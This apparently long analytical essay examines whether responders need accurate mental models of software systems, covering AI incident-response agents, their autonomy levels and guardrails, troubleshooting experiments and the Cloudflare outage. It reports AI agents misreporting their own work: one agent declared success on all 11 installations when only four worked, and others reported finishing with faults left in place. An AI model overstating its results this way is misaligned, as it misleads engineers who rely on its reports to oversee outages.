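A more recent form of the view is that engineers should replace faulty code as readily as they now replace faulty servers. The programmer Chad Fowler coined the term "immutable infrastructure" in 2013 for the practice of never repairing a running server. Engineers instead delete it and build an identical one from a script. Fowler now argues that AI has made code so easy to produce that programmers should regenerate a component instead of editing it. If this were taken to its conclusion, responders would need to understand a faulty component no better than they understand a faulty disk. They would replace it and check that the new one passed its tests.

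Charity Majors of Honeycomb, a company that makes tools for software engineers, has done much to publicise Fowler's idea, but she does not go that far. In *AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less*, Majors (2026) writes that code has become "disposable and regenerable". Honeycomb deletes the oldest machine in one of its messaging systems every Tuesday, so its engineers know that they can replace these machines safely. But she says she is not telling anyone to release code without reading it, or claiming that AI will eventually write all code from specifications, "bypassing human understanding". She thinks whether the approach can work depends on how much a specification can capture. Writing down everything users expect of a system is hard, she notes, as anyone who has moved a large database has learned, and the necessary tools do not exist yet.

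Majors also considers the inability to regenerate code a sign that engineers do not understand it, because they don't know what they have promised users or which other programs depend on the code. She therefore treats the ability to replace a component as evidence that a team understands what the component has to do. Her view does not support running systems that nobody understands.

The comparison with servers is also weak for outages, because a rebuilt server runs software that has worked before, while regenerated code is new and may have new faults. If the specification left out the requirement that the first version violated, the second version may violate it too. A specification for the shop's payment program could easily describe every step of a purchase without mentioning that the program must close its database connections. Dark debt is even harder to remove by regenerating code,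 since new versions of Snoopy and the server's log that met the same specifications would have blocked each other again.

Better testing could reduce the first of these problems. *Owning Code in the Age of AI* (2026), on Mozilla.ai's blog, proposes recording how people use a service and replaying it in an isolated copy. A replay of one busy afternoon would probably have exposed the shop's fault before the release, but it would not show how the program behaves under conditions that have never occurred.

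### Knowing which action is safe

The main objection to acting before diagnosis is that responders still have to know which action is safe. Engineers at the STELLA workshop worried that trying to fix one problem without knowing its cause would create another. The most drastic mitigation SNAFUcatchers discuss is moving a company's whole operation to a backup site. Companies do this so rarely that they cannot be sure it will work, and if it fails they may be unable to go back.

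Sillito and Kutomi found cases that justify this caution. One responder, trying to speed up a database copy, accidentally deleted about 300 gigabytes of data, some of it permanently. In another incident, rolling back a faulty configuration produced an untested combination of settings that turned out to be incompatible.

A calculation shows when the risk is worth taking. Suppose a mitigation takes *t* minutes to try and works with probability *p*, and diagnosing the failure and then ending it would take *d* minutes. Trying the mitigation first takes *t* + (1 − *p*)*d* minutes on average, which is less than *d* if *p* is greater than *t*/*d*. In the shop's outage, diagnosis and rollback together took 50 minutes and the rollback alone took 10, so rolling back on suspicion would have been worthwhile if it had more than a one in five chance of working. If a failed attempt does damage that takes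 *h* minutes to undo, *p* has to be greater than (*t* + *h*)/(*d* + *h*). If undoing the damage took an hour, the engineer would have to be about 64% sure that the rollback would work. Investigating while the rollback runs would lower both thresholds.

The two sides therefore disagree largely about *h*, the harm a wrong guess can do. Supporters of early mitigation reply that engineers can reduce and measure this harm before an outage begins. Fox and his colleagues worked on an undo function for a mail server so that operators could try a remedy without fear of permanent damage. Google advises engineers planning a major release to make sure every service the release depends on has a "big red button" for emergencies.

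Such precautions work only if people use them regularly. Brown and Patterson observed that recovery code is hard to test and therefore often faulty, and they wanted companies to run it routinely in the live system. Mace thinks that nobody can know all the effects of a mitigation until they have used it for real. Sillito and Kutomi describe a company whose database backups had been failing for some time. The warning emails were not arriving either, so the responders discovered the problem only when they needed a backup.

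Brown and Patterson also wanted operators to practise on realistic simulated failures, partly to help them "calibrate their mental models of the system". So even the founders of recovery-oriented computing expected operators to need mental models, but they proposed doing much of the learning in advance, when mistakes do less harm.

This is a good answer for small, reversible actions such as restarting one component or draining one location. It is less convincing for actions that alter stored data or move a whole service, which are hard to rehearse fully and hard to undo. A rehearsal on a healthy system may also give little idea of what the same action will do to a broken one. Sillito and Kutomi describe an incident in which a service had become slow and was partly down. An automatic safeguard checked each machine, received no proper answer and took it out of use. The machines were healthy,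 but the safeguard removed all of them and turned a partial outage into a complete one. The rule was sensible for a single broken machine, but to make it safe here, its designers would have had to foresee a failure in which healthy machines all appeared broken.

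## The view that AI can do the diagnosis

That safeguard applied a fixed rule, so it could not allow for a situation its designers had not foreseen. An AI responder is an AI agent, a language model that can run commands and use other tools, that investigates incidents and proposes or carries out mitigations. If every machine appeared to have broken at once, it might do better than the safeguard by looking for another explanation before removing them all. Some engineers now think AI can hold the detailed picture of a system that responders have so far kept in their heads, so that operators could manage with a much rougher one.

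*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou and colleagues, states this view most fully. Two of its authors, Stevan Malesevic and Christopher Heiser, announced it on Google Cloud's blog on 28 May 2026. Companies hope AI will bring a fourfold gain in programming productivity, and the paper argues that the cost of running services would rise too if engineers still had to deal with every failure themselves. Papapanagiotou and colleagues conclude that AI agents must carry out mitigations as well as advise the people who do.

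Faster change also makes rollbacks riskier. If programmers have released dozens of changes since the last version that worked, going back to it undoes them all, perhaps including security patches. Papapanagiotou and colleagues would rather switch off the faulty feature alone, or have AI write and release a correction during the incident. Both require a more exact diagnosis than a rollback does, because someone has to find out which change is at fault. If they are right, the more software AI writes, the less a company can rely on rollbacks to restore service before anyone understands the failure.

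Cook thought that no mental model could be both complete and up to date, but an AI responder can look up how the system is arranged now instead of remembering it. According to Malesevic and Heiser, Google's agents consult data on which services exist and how they depend on each other before forming a hypothesis. In Google's 2026 podcast *Matt Zelesko and the Future of SRE*, the company's head of site reliability engineering calls for a "living diagram" of dependencies and thinks AI can do much of the work of maintaining it. NeuBird already sells an agent that uses such a map to take charge of incidents, according to Stevens (2026) in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*.

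A map can still be incomplete, and Woods' theorem covers any single agent, which would include an AI. In the Logstash incident, a map of which services call each other could easily have left out Snoopy, which only recorded operators' commands. An AI responder's commands on that server would presumably have hung too.

### How an AI responder handles an incident

Google's system, AI Operator, is the first to respond to an alert. It starts several investigations at once, such as reading logs, checking the state of the machines and inspecting related programs, and it can start more agents for deeper analysis. It uses examples of how Google's engineers investigated similar incidents to guide its reasoning. It forms hypotheses about the cause and tests them, much as Google's handbook advises people to. The engineer on call can follow the reasoning on a screen, comment on each step and redirect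 the agent.

AI Operator chooses a mitigation after it has settled on a root cause. Mace, also writing for Google, warned against this order, though it matters less if the investigation takes only a few minutes. Google Cloud has demonstrated an approach closer to Mace's on a simulated outage. The model classifies the symptoms and picks from a fixed set of generic mitigations.

AI Operator cannot carry out the mitigation directly. It sends a request to Actus, a separate control program that keeps a list of permitted actions and turns the request into an exact plan. Actus then does a trial run that changes nothing, confirms that the action relates to an open incident and checks for other actions already under way. Before draining a location, it also checks that the remaining locations have enough capacity. If the risk looks too high, Actus holds the action until a person approves it. Engineers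 can also stop all agent activity with an emergency "Red Button".

These checks follow fixed rules, so they still apply when the AI's reasoning is wrong. A capacity check would probably have stopped the safeguard that removed every healthy machine. But the checks establish only that an action is safe to try, and a safe action aimed at the wrong cause still wastes time. In the earlier calculation, Actus reduces *h*, the time needed to undo the damage from a failed attempt. The rest of the benefit has to come from AI Operator diagnosing faster and choosing mitigations that are more likely to work.

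After a mitigation, AI Operator waits for a set period to see whether the alert clears. If it doesn't, the agent investigates again and looks for another remedy. When it cannot identify the cause, or the situation falls outside its limits, it passes the incident to an engineer with a record of its whole investigation. This should reduce the disruption that SNAFUcatchers observed when newcomers had to interrupt busy colleagues to learn what those colleagues had tried. The engineer must still read the record and decide how much of it to believe.

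An experiment by Li and colleagues at the University of Washington supports keeping the checks separate from the agent that does the work. They asked an AI agent to install 11 applications from source code. When the agent judged its own work, it declared success every time, but only four applications worked. When a second agent was the judge, all 11 worked, but the process took more than twice as long.

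### How much the AI may do on its own

Papapanagiotou and colleagues define five levels of autonomy according to who does each part of the work.

| Level | Investigates | Approves the action | Carries it out | Directs a response that needs several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1 | AI | Person | Person | Person |
| L2 | AI | Person | AI | Person |
| L3 | AI | AI | AI | Person |
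| L4 | AI | AI | AI | AI |

At L3 the AI may act alone only in well-defined situations. An L4 system would handle an incident from start to finish even when no playbook covered it, trying other remedies if the first one failed and reversing any that made things worse. AI Operator now works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. An agent may move up only after sustained success on past incidents whose correct answers engineers have verified.

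Google's immediate aim is for AI to handle routine, predictable incidents so that engineers can focus on new and complex ones. Hochstein says that combining people's knowledge affects recovery time most in incidents like the latter. So even the strongest advocates of AI diagnosis leave the cases that demand the most understanding to people, at least for now. Zelesko is even more cautious in the podcast, saying that Google wants a person involved whenever an agent changes a running service.

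Other companies set a similar limit. Anthropic's *Claude on call*, by the engineer Sachin Malhotra, describes how the company uses its model Claude as first responder when the system that builds and tests its software fails. Claude does this through Claude Tag, a product for Slack that Anthropic launched in June 2026 (Wheatley, *Anthropic debuts Claude Tag, a more capable AI teammate*, 2026).

At ten one night, a colleague told Malhotra that about 44 tests on a new service were not running. Malhotra asked Claude, which found that the tests had disappeared when somebody switched on a feature that morning, and that it would be safe to switch it off. The colleague did so, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that errors were back to their normal level. This was an L1 response, since the AI investigated and a person made the change. Claude also writes code fixes, which the on-call engineer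 reviews before release.

The team behind Kiro, Amazon's AI programming tool, also gives its agent the most freedom when it is investigating. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) reports that 96.9% of the agent's actions only read information and so could do little harm. After one alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, the agent took 13 minutes and 35 seconds to produce a diagnosis. It narrowed the cause to a software fault or a shortage of capacity but left the choice between them open. The engineer on call read the findings and completed the diagnosis by deciding what to do, which took one sentence to type.

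### Where the AI gets its knowledge

A language model's training covers a great deal about software in general, but it does not automatically cover how one company has arranged its system or how that system failed last month. Li and colleagues compare most existing AI responders to "a freshly hired on-call engineer for a single incident", because they discard their findings when the incident ends. If the same fault recurs, they have to diagnose it again.

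In October 2026 Li and colleagues proposed a "self-defining operator", an agent that writes down what it learns and uses it in later incidents. It keeps a summary of the application's parts and their dependencies, and revises it when programmers change the code. After each incident it writes a playbook, which explains how to recognise and repair that type of fault and includes scripts for doing so. It also writes detectors, small conventional programs that look for signs of a known fault and point to the relevant playbooks. One detector looks for programs that refer to a missing settings file. The detectors run without a language model, so the operator uses the costly model only when something seems to be wrong.

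These files hold much of what an experienced responder knows. The summary describes the system's structure and the playbooks describe its past failures, but knowledge of its behavior under load still has to come largely from live measurements. People can read and correct all of the files, so in principle an engineer could also learn the system from them.

Li and colleagues tested the operator by introducing faults into four open-source applications. After it had learned from 50 incidents, they froze its memory and gave it 30 incidents with familiar types of fault and 30 with unfamiliar ones. They compared it with an agent that used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but had no memory.

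On familiar faults, memory cut the agent's median time by 52%, from 584 seconds to 282. On unfamiliar faults, the agents with and without memory took about equally long. Memory did not help the agent solve more incidents. The agent with memory fully diagnosed and repaired 60% of the familiar faults, compared with 63% for the agent without it, a difference of one incident. Both agents solved 57% of the unfamiliar faults.

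The times are also not quite times to mitigate, because the clock stopped when the agent reported that it had finished, even if it was mistaken. Both agents left faults in place in more than a quarter of the familiar incidents. The experiment therefore shows that an AI responder with a record of earlier failures can work faster, but not that it restores service more often. Newer agents succeed more often on such tests. Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing Devin Oncall* that the agent their company sells solved every incident in a version of the benchmark that Li and colleagues adapted.

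The form of the memory also matters. In a separate run of 200 incidents, Li and colleagues gave another agent summaries and full records of its earlier incidents and let it choose which to consult. It solved only 32%, compared with 63% for an agent without memory and 65% for the self-defining operator. After finding a record that looked relevant, it tended to pursue the explanation in that record even when later evidence pointed to a different one. Allspaw's review described human responders who make the same mistake.

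At Google and Anthropic, much of the AI's knowledge comes from people. One of Claude's guides covers a particular type of fault in 617 lines and includes every step Malhotra takes in a typical investigation. He made it by working through an incident with Claude and then asking Claude to write down the method. Claude also keeps a log of lessons from past incidents, which it reads before each new investigation. One lesson comes from Malhotra's mistake of relying on a settings file before checking the measurements.

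Google uses AI to reconstruct its responders' actions from their messages, notes and commands. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, the system suggests which actions ended it, and the engineer confirms or corrects the list. Google tests its agents every night on recent incidents, and marks a mitigation as correct only if every detail matches, including the program and version to roll back.

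This method depends on people who can recognise the right answer. If AI handled nearly every incident, Google would have fewer human investigations to learn from, while its systems kept changing. The problem may be manageable, because it is easier to confirm what ended an outage afterwards than to find the remedy during it. However, a service can recover for reasons unrelated to the last action anyone took, and an engineer needs some understanding of the system to tell whether that action fixed it.

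### Effects on recovery time

Google's best evidence is for an AI system that gives engineers modest help. When an engineer declares an incident, the system searches measurements, logs, playbooks and similar past incidents, then suggests one likely cause and some steps for checking it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that these suggestions cut mean time to mitigate by 10% in an A/B test, which compares cases with and without the feature. That would save between five and six minutes in the shop's 55-minute outage.

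An A/B test is better evidence than a comparison of this year's outages with last year's, because many other things may have changed between the two years. But Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not report how many incidents the test included, how Google divided them into groups or how uncertain the result is. A few very long outages can also change a mean considerably.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues report a much larger cut, of roughly 44%, from "investigation dashboards". Google's software builds one of these pages for each incident, showing the most relevant graphs, past incidents and instructions. The software also runs checks for particular symptoms, chosen from more than a hundred that product teams have written. The 44% figure applies only to "supported incidents", and they do not describe the comparison behind it. Supported incidents are presumably those for which somebody has already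 written suitable checks, so they would tend to be failures that people understand well. The 10% figure is therefore the better guide to what AI adds in general, although it comes from a different tool.

Neither figure shows what would happen if operators understood their systems poorly. In both cases, AI supplied information to Google's engineers, who could judge it against what they already knew. AI Operator comes closer to replacing that knowledge. It has run in thousands of incidents, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report its success rate or its effect on recovery time.

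Anthropic reports that Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, and that in the fastest cases it identifies the root cause within four minutes. Malhotra says that such a problem used to take an hour to investigate and fix. But he gives no measurements from before Claude took over, and he admits that its first answer is sometimes wrong. Failures in this system mainly delay Anthropic's own programmers, so a wrong answer probably does less harm than it would in a service that customers use.

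If AI could reliably diagnose failures this fast, responders would have less reason to act on suspicion. In the shop's outage, an immediate rollback, which takes 10 minutes, was worth trying first if it had more than a 20% chance of working. A 14-minute diagnosis would cut the time to find the cause and then roll back from 50 minutes to 24, which would raise that threshold to about 42%. The engineer could still start the rollback while the AI investigated, which would combine this view with Mace's.

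### What people would still need to know

Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that as AI takes over routine mitigation, "attempting to artificially preserve unscalable manual intervention skills is counterproductive". They want engineers to stop responding to incidents directly and instead design the limits within which AI agents act and verify the data that Google uses to test the agents.

They propose a similar change in how people oversee new software. Reviewers who had to read four to ten times as much code would tire and start approving it without much thought, so engineers should review "Designs, Intent, and Policies" instead. Engineers would write a detailed specification with AI and approve it before any AI produced the code. A separate agent would write the tests, to avoid repeating the coding agent's mistakes.

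The argument about code review is persuasive, since a careless review doesn't protect anyone. It also applies to incidents, which is a problem for Google's plan. At L2 an engineer has to approve the AI's mitigation, often under time pressure, and one who knows little about the system could approve it as thoughtlessly as a tired reviewer approves code. The engineer can check the trial run and the AI's written reasoning, but still needs to know enough to notice what is missing from them.

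The podcast's host, Matt Siegler, asked Zelesko what happens if automation does most of the work, then reaches its limit and returns control to somebody with no experience of the problem. Zelesko replied that engineers should keep some knowledge of Google's infrastructure, but that it could be "abstracted up a few levels". They would know less about each service and more about how the services fit together. AI could store the details and teach them to engineers as needed. He also expects engineers to be on call far less often, which would give them fewer chances to learn from incidents.

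Knowledge at this level would be enough for some outages. An engineer who knew only that the shop's payment program used a database, and that a new release had gone out that morning, could sensibly approve a rollback. Such knowledge would have been less useful in the Logstash incident, where the important fact was that Snoopy depended on the log. A higher-level picture would probably omit such details because they rarely matter. An AI could supply them during the outage, but only if it had recorded them or looked for them.

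The plan also has to allow for failures of the AI. In their post announcing the paper, Malesevic and Heiser list principles that say every agent must have a well-defined backup, automated or manual, and Google's emergency plans must cover failures of its AI. A manual backup requires people who can still do the work. They would be most likely to have to do it in a large outage that disabled the AI along with the services it managed. In one of the STELLA incidents, the failure of Apache disabled the monitoring tools in this way.

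## Does a more accurate mental model shorten recovery?

A company that keeps people as a manual backup has to decide how much they should know about its systems. That depends on how much time the knowledge saves in an outage. Case studies cannot settle this, because nobody can rerun an outage with responders who know less. Psychologists have run roughly that experiment on small devices, comparing people they had taught how a device worked with people who did not know.

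### Experiments with a control panel

*The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (Kieras and Bovair, 1983) used a panel with a power switch, a selector, two buttons and four lights. Forty people had to make one of the lights flash. They learned ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for various faults. Half of them learned the procedures by rote. The other half first studied a diagram and a short explanation, which presented the panel as the controls of a weapon on the starship Enterprise. In this account, power flowed from the ship to a booster and on to two accumulators, and the selector set which accumulator fed the weapon.

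The people who had studied the diagram took an average of 194 seconds to learn a procedure, compared with 270 for the others. Across three tests, the last a week later, they chose a correct procedure 80% of the time, compared with 67%. They carried out the procedures they had learned in 16.8 seconds instead of 20.1.

Studying the diagram took 19 minutes but shortened training by less than 13. At 3.3 seconds saved per use, a learner would have to operate the device about 115 times to make up the difference. This matters less for outages, because responders can study a system while it is working, without keeping users waiting.

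The gap between 80% and 67% also needs careful reading, because Kieras and Bovair counted an attempt as wrong if it included unnecessary steps, even if it reached the right result. The most common error in both groups was to try the second accumulator when it could not help. In an outage, this would be like trying a failover that doesn't work, which wastes time but may do no other harm.

The diagram even made one kind of error more common, in which people wrongly concluded that the device could not work and so did not press the firing button. This accounted for 28% of errors among people who had studied the diagram and 5% among the others. People also did not always draw the conclusions the diagram allowed. When the main accumulator's light was on but the weapon did not fire, the weapon itself had to be broken, yet about 80% of those who had studied the diagram went on to try the other accumulator.

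In a second experiment, ten students had to work out the procedures for themselves. On the first fault, the five without the diagram tried an average of 46.6 actions, and the five with it tried 9.8. Over all eight faults, the averages were 23.1 and 9.2. When the students repeated the same faults, those without the diagram needed only 8.2 actions by their third time through, about as many as the others. The diagram therefore helped a great deal with new faults but hardly at all with faults a student had already solved twice. The diagram stayed on the wall throughout, so the students did not have to remember the model.

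*A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* (Kieras, 1984) tested which part of the knowledge was responsible. Thirty students each tried to operate the device in ten situations.

| What the students learned beforehand | Average actions tried |
|---|---|
| Nothing about how the device worked | 24.3 |
| The imaginary physics of the weapon | 17.7 |
| What connected to what, with the spaceship story | 6.3 |
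| What connected to what, without the story | 6.3 |

The difference between the first two groups could easily be due to chance, since each had only five students. The effect of knowing the connections was much larger and statistically reliable. A computer program that Kieras wrote could also work out the procedures from only these connections and some general rules about the flow of power.

This is knowledge of structure, one of the three kinds of knowledge that responders use. The responders in the Logstash incident lacked a fact of the same kind.

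### Knowledge of the system and skill at searching

A person can know a system well and still search it badly for faults. *Learning to Troubleshoot* (Jonassen and Hung, 2006), a review of research on technicians, doctors and mechanics, distinguishes knowledge of a particular system from knowledge of general theory, of how to carry out tests and of how to search. It cites work by Johnson and colleagues in which good and poor troubleshooters did not differ in theoretical knowledge. This agrees with Kieras's finding that knowing the physics of the weapon did not reliably help.

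One way to find a fault is to test the middle of a system, work out which half contains the fault, and repeat. If a request passes through 64 programs in turn and one of them is corrupting it, an engineer who checks them one by one will need about 32 checks on average, while one who halves the range each time will need six. Halving the range depends on knowing the system's structure, in this case the order in which the programs run.

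Research for the Dutch navy comes closer to separating the two. Raaijmakers and Verduyn (1996), in *Individual differences and the effects of an information aid*, gave unfamiliar faults to naval engineers from the control centres of frigates. The number of faults an engineer solved correlated at 0.85 with the engineer's system knowledge. Knowledge could therefore account statistically for about 72% of the variation in how many faults engineers solved, although abler engineers may have both learned more and searched better.

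Their second experiment largely avoids this problem. They gave engineers a simple help facility that supplied the system knowledge they lacked, and the proportion of correct solutions rose from 62% to 89%. Electrical and mechanical engineers gained equally. The facility presumably did not change the engineers' general ability, so the result is some of the best evidence that system knowledge itself improves diagnosis. It also supports the view that AI can supply this knowledge, because the engineers did not have to learn it beforehand.

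Helping novices only with search strategy was less successful. *Training of systematic diagnosis*, another Dutch naval study, found that novices had trouble recalling relevant knowledge when they needed it and keeping track of where they were in a diagnosis. The researchers built a computer system to guide them, but its support for search strategy was ineffective, possibly because the novices lacked basic troubleshooting skills.

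*Cognitive task analysis and innovation of training* (Schaafstal, Schraagen and van Berlo, 2000) describes structured troubleshooting, a method that teaches technicians a general search strategy together with a breakdown of the equipment into functions at several levels of detail. Technicians who learned it solved twice as many malfunctions as those who took the traditional course, and in less time. According to *Structured Troubleshooting*, a conference paper on the same method, the navy could also have shortened the traditional course by a third without loss of performance.

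The improvement is large, and Schaafstal and colleagues measured speed as well as success. But the new course changed both the strategy and how technicians learned about the equipment, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. The other naval results suggest that the strategy alone would have achieved little.

According to Jonassen and Hung, people who have handled many faults rely less on reasoning from a model of the system and more on cases they remember. An experienced mechanic, for example, first checks the part that tends to fail in cars of that make and age. The students in the second control-panel experiment may have begun to do something similar by their third time through. If responders work the same way, the accuracy of their mental models should matter most in failures unlike any they have seen.

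### From small devices to large services

None of these experiments used a large software service, and the differences do not all point the same way.

The control panel had four hidden parts, and its design never changed. A learner could acquire a complete and correct model of it in 19 minutes, but Cook thought no one could acquire such a model of a large service. Jonassen and Hung report that most problems troubleshooters meet also have a single fault, but one of the incidents that Sillito and Kutomi analysed happened only because three separate conditions occurred together. A responder who knew every connection might still be unable to predict such a combination.

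Other differences suggest that understanding could save more time in a large service than on the panel. A student who pressed the wrong button lost a second or two and could try again. The rollback in the hypothetical shop outage took ten minutes. If every action took that long, the difference between 46.6 actions and 9.8 would be about six hours. Some mitigations also cause damage. A large service has far more possible causes to try, which should slow blind search much more than a search guided by knowledge of the connections.

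However, the students could only route power around a broken accumulator, not roll the panel back to an earlier working state. A responder who can roll back a system may need only a list of recent releases. The experiments are therefore most relevant to failures that the usual generic mitigations do not resolve.

They also mostly compare a correct model with none, whereas responders usually have a model that is right in some places, out of date in others and missing elsewhere. A confident but wrong belief could be worse than ignorance. The students who gave up without pressing the firing button are a mild example.

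Research on programmers does not yet settle whether a more accurate mental model shortens recovery. Heinonen and colleagues say the field has poorly defined concepts and lacks a shared body of knowledge, and they call for studies of programmers who use modern practices and tools. They also left out studies of mental models shared by a group, although most large incidents involve a group. Li and Coblenz's comparison is closer to incident response. Developers who knew their code well finished sooner, but the comparison covers only seven people.

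### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

A detailed timeline can at least show how long a wrong belief lasted in a real outage. Cloudflare delivers web pages for other companies and screens out attacks and automated visitors (bots). On 18 November 2025 it had its worst outage since 2019 and published an account of it the same day (Cloudflare, 2025).

At 11:05 UTC, engineers had begun gradually changing the permissions on a database. A program queried this database every five minutes to build a file for Cloudflare's bot detector. The change made the query return many duplicate entries. The detector normally used about 60 entries and could accept at most 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software that handled customers' traffic crashed.

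| Time (UTC) | Minutes since first errors | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11:28 | 0 | Customers' visitors begin to see errors |
| 11:32 | 4 | Engineers start investigating |
| 13:05 | 97 | A bypass reduces the harm to some services |
| 13:37 | 129 | Engineers are confident that the bot file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | 176 | They stop the production of new files and successfully test an old one |
| 14:30 | 182 | The old file is in place everywhere and most services work |
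| 17:06 | 338 | All services are back to normal |

Even the start time of the outage is uncertain. Cloudflare lists the first errors at 11:28 in its timeline, but writes elsewhere in the same account that significant failures began at 11:20.

The engineers at first suspected a very large attack, and they had good reason to. The network kept recovering and failing again, which Cloudflare describes as "very unusual behavior for an internal error", and the company had recently faced a series of large attacks. Its status page also went down, coincidentally, although another company hosted it and it did not depend on Cloudflare. This made some engineers think that an attacker was targeting both the network and the status page.

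The network repeatedly recovered and failed again because only some of the database's machines had received the permission change, so each new file was good or bad depending on which machine answered the query. An engineer who knew that the file was rebuilt every five minutes might have noticed that the network's condition changed at the same intervals. This pattern, which had suggested an attack, could then have led the engineer to suspect the file.

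Cloudflare does not say when its engineers abandoned the attack theory. It was their main explanation for at most about two hours, from the start of the investigation at 11:32 until 13:37, and possibly for much less. For much of that time they were also working on a symptom, the failures of Workers KV, a data store that many other Cloudflare services use. They tried to relieve these failures by redirecting traffic and limiting accounts.

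Cloudflare does not describe a single observation that corrected the engineers either. One misleading clue, the network's recovery between failures, disappeared without their help once every machine in the database had received the change and every new file was bad. The engineers eventually traced the errors to the bot detector and its file.

If somebody had known the cause when the investigation began, the engineers could have saved up to 125 of the 182 minutes it took to restore most services. That is about two thirds, compared with roughly half in the Etsy outage. It is an upper limit because even an engineer who knew the system very well would have needed some time to connect the file with the errors.

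Much of the outage would have remained even with a faster diagnosis. After the engineers identified the file, they needed another 53 minutes to stop generating it, test an older version and send that version to the whole network. Some services did not recover until 17:06. For example, people who had been unable to log in to Cloudflare's dashboard all tried at once and overloaded it for most of an hour.

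The engineers also reduced the harm before they knew the cause. The 13:05 bypass sent some services' requests through an older version of the traffic software, which had the same problem but was less affected. Cloudflare's planned improvements include more switches that can turn off a feature across the whole network and stricter checks on files the company generates itself. The checks might have prevented the outage. A switch might have shortened it, but someone would first have had to suspect the bot detector.

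### Why average recovery times settle little

Comparing average recovery times before and after a company trains its responders can mislead, because outages differ so much in length that an average can change considerably by chance. Less than three weeks after its November outage, counted here as 182 minutes, Cloudflare had another that lasted about 25 minutes. The average of the two is about 104 minutes, far from the length of either outage.

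The 15 incidents that Sillito and Kutomi collected in interviews show the same problem. Mitigation took minutes in two of them, hours in ten, days in two and a week in one. If we count "minutes" as half an hour, "hours" as four hours and "days" as three days, the mean is 23.5 hours, although 12 of the incidents took four hours or less. The three longest account for 88% of the total time.

If better mental models had halved the length of all ten four-hour incidents, responders would have noticed a great improvement, but the mean would have fallen by only 6%. If only the week-long incident had been shorter, lasting four days, the mean would have fallen by 20%. In all three of the longest incidents, a service had outgrown some limit, and the engineers had to add capacity or change the code. That work probably took up some of the recovery time, and a quicker diagnosis would not have shortened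 it.

A rough calculation suggests that 100 incidents a year are too few to reliably detect a 10% improvement in recovery time. Suppose a company has that many incidents, the standard deviation of its recovery times (a measure of their spread) is twice the mean, and training shortens each recovery by 10%. The standard error, the typical chance error in a year's average, is 2 ÷ √100, or 20% of the mean, which is twice the improvement. Average recovery time then has roughly a one in three chance of being longer in the year after the training than in the year before.

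To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement with the usual statistical test, the company would need about 5,700 incidents in each period. If training halved recovery times, about 160 would be enough. Few companies have thousands of comparable incidents, so most could detect only a very large effect this way. Davidovič criticizes such averages because of problems like these, which also make the 10% cut in Google's A/B test hard to judge.

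The median, the middle value when incidents are arranged by length, is less sensitive to extreme cases. In the example based on Sillito and Kutomi's incidents, it is four hours, and it would still be four hours if the week-long incident had lasted a month. A median can therefore hide what happens in the longest outages, where users lose most and a poor mental model may do the most damage.

### Experience, tools and authority

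Even a company with thousands of incidents could not isolate the effect of mental models simply by comparing its more and less knowledgeable responders. People who know a system well have usually worked on it for years, and they may also have permission to roll back a release without asking, access to tools that newer colleagues cannot use, and a good idea of whom to call. If the shop's engineer had waited 25 minutes for a manager to approve her rollback, the outage would have lasted 80 minutes instead of 55, even with the same mental model.

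Knowing whom to ask can partly replace knowing the system. Etsy's engineers did not all have to know how the blog worked, because they could call a colleague who did. A well-connected engineer might score no better than a newcomer on a survey of responders' knowledge but would probably end the outage sooner. Comparisons between companies have a similar problem. A company that keeps accurate diagrams of its services is probably also more likely to test its rollbacks and backups, and any of these habits could explain its shorter outages.

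These factors would make knowledge look more useful than it is, but the way companies assign incidents has the opposite effect, because the hardest ones go to the people who know most. Suppose junior engineers resolve 90 easy incidents in 20 minutes each and pass 10 hard ones to experts, who resolve them in 120 minutes each. The junior engineers would have needed 240 minutes for each hard one. The company's records would show experts taking six times as long as junior engineers, even though the experts halved the length of every incident they handled.

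Analysts can't easily compare only incidents of similar difficulty, because people often judge difficulty by how long an incident took, which is the result the analysts want to explain. If analysts test responders' knowledge afterwards, longer outages may go with greater knowledge because responders learned about the system during them.

### An experiment that could decide the question

The experiments are strong evidence that knowing how a system's parts connect helps people deal with unfamiliar faults in fairly small and stable equipment. The same is plausibly true of large services, and Cloudflare's outage is consistent with this. How many minutes this knowledge saves in a typical serious outage is unknown.

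Researchers could test whether a more accurate mental model shortens recovery by introducing faults into a realistic copy of a large service. Each engineer would study an accurate map of one half of the service, chosen at random, and a year-old map of the other half, without knowing which was which. All the engineers would have the same tools, permissions and colleagues to call on. Since each engineer would handle faults in both halves, differences in general skill and experience would largely cancel out.

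Before each fault, the engineers would predict what certain actions would do to the service. These predictions would be a better measure of how accurate their mental models are than their own ratings of how well they know the system. Some of the faults should be fixable with a rollback or restart, and others should involve a hidden dependency, as in the Logstash incident. The researchers could then see whether a more accurate mental model shortens outages in general or only those that a rollback or restart doesn't end.

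Such a study could use forty engineers, each handling eight faults, four in each half of the service. That would provide 160 incidents of each kind, which by the earlier calculation should be enough to detect a halving of recovery time, but not a 10% improvement. Some engineers should also receive no map for part of the service. This would show whether an outdated map is better or worse than none, which is important for systems that change every day.

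## Which outages last until someone finds the cause?

Knowledge of a system saves responders the most time when a rollback, restart or other generic mitigation does not end the failure. The overall value of that knowledge therefore depends on how common such failures are and how long they last. Their share of incidents can be very different from their share of total outage time.

### Incidents and minutes

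In *How to Fight Production Incidents?*, Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues (2022) studied 152 severe incidents at Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat and video-call service. They examined why the incidents occurred, how engineers resolved them and what delayed the response. All the incidents had complete postmortems. According to Satarin's (2023) slides on the study, one incident was in the highest severity class, about 30% were in the next and about 70% were in the one below that.

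A sample of severe incidents probably contains too few of the failures that generic mitigations end fastest. If an automatic rollback ends a failure in three minutes, the incident may never count as severe, and nobody may write a full postmortem. Liu, Lu and colleagues also chose severe incidents for *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?*, taking hundreds from Microsoft's cloud service Azure.

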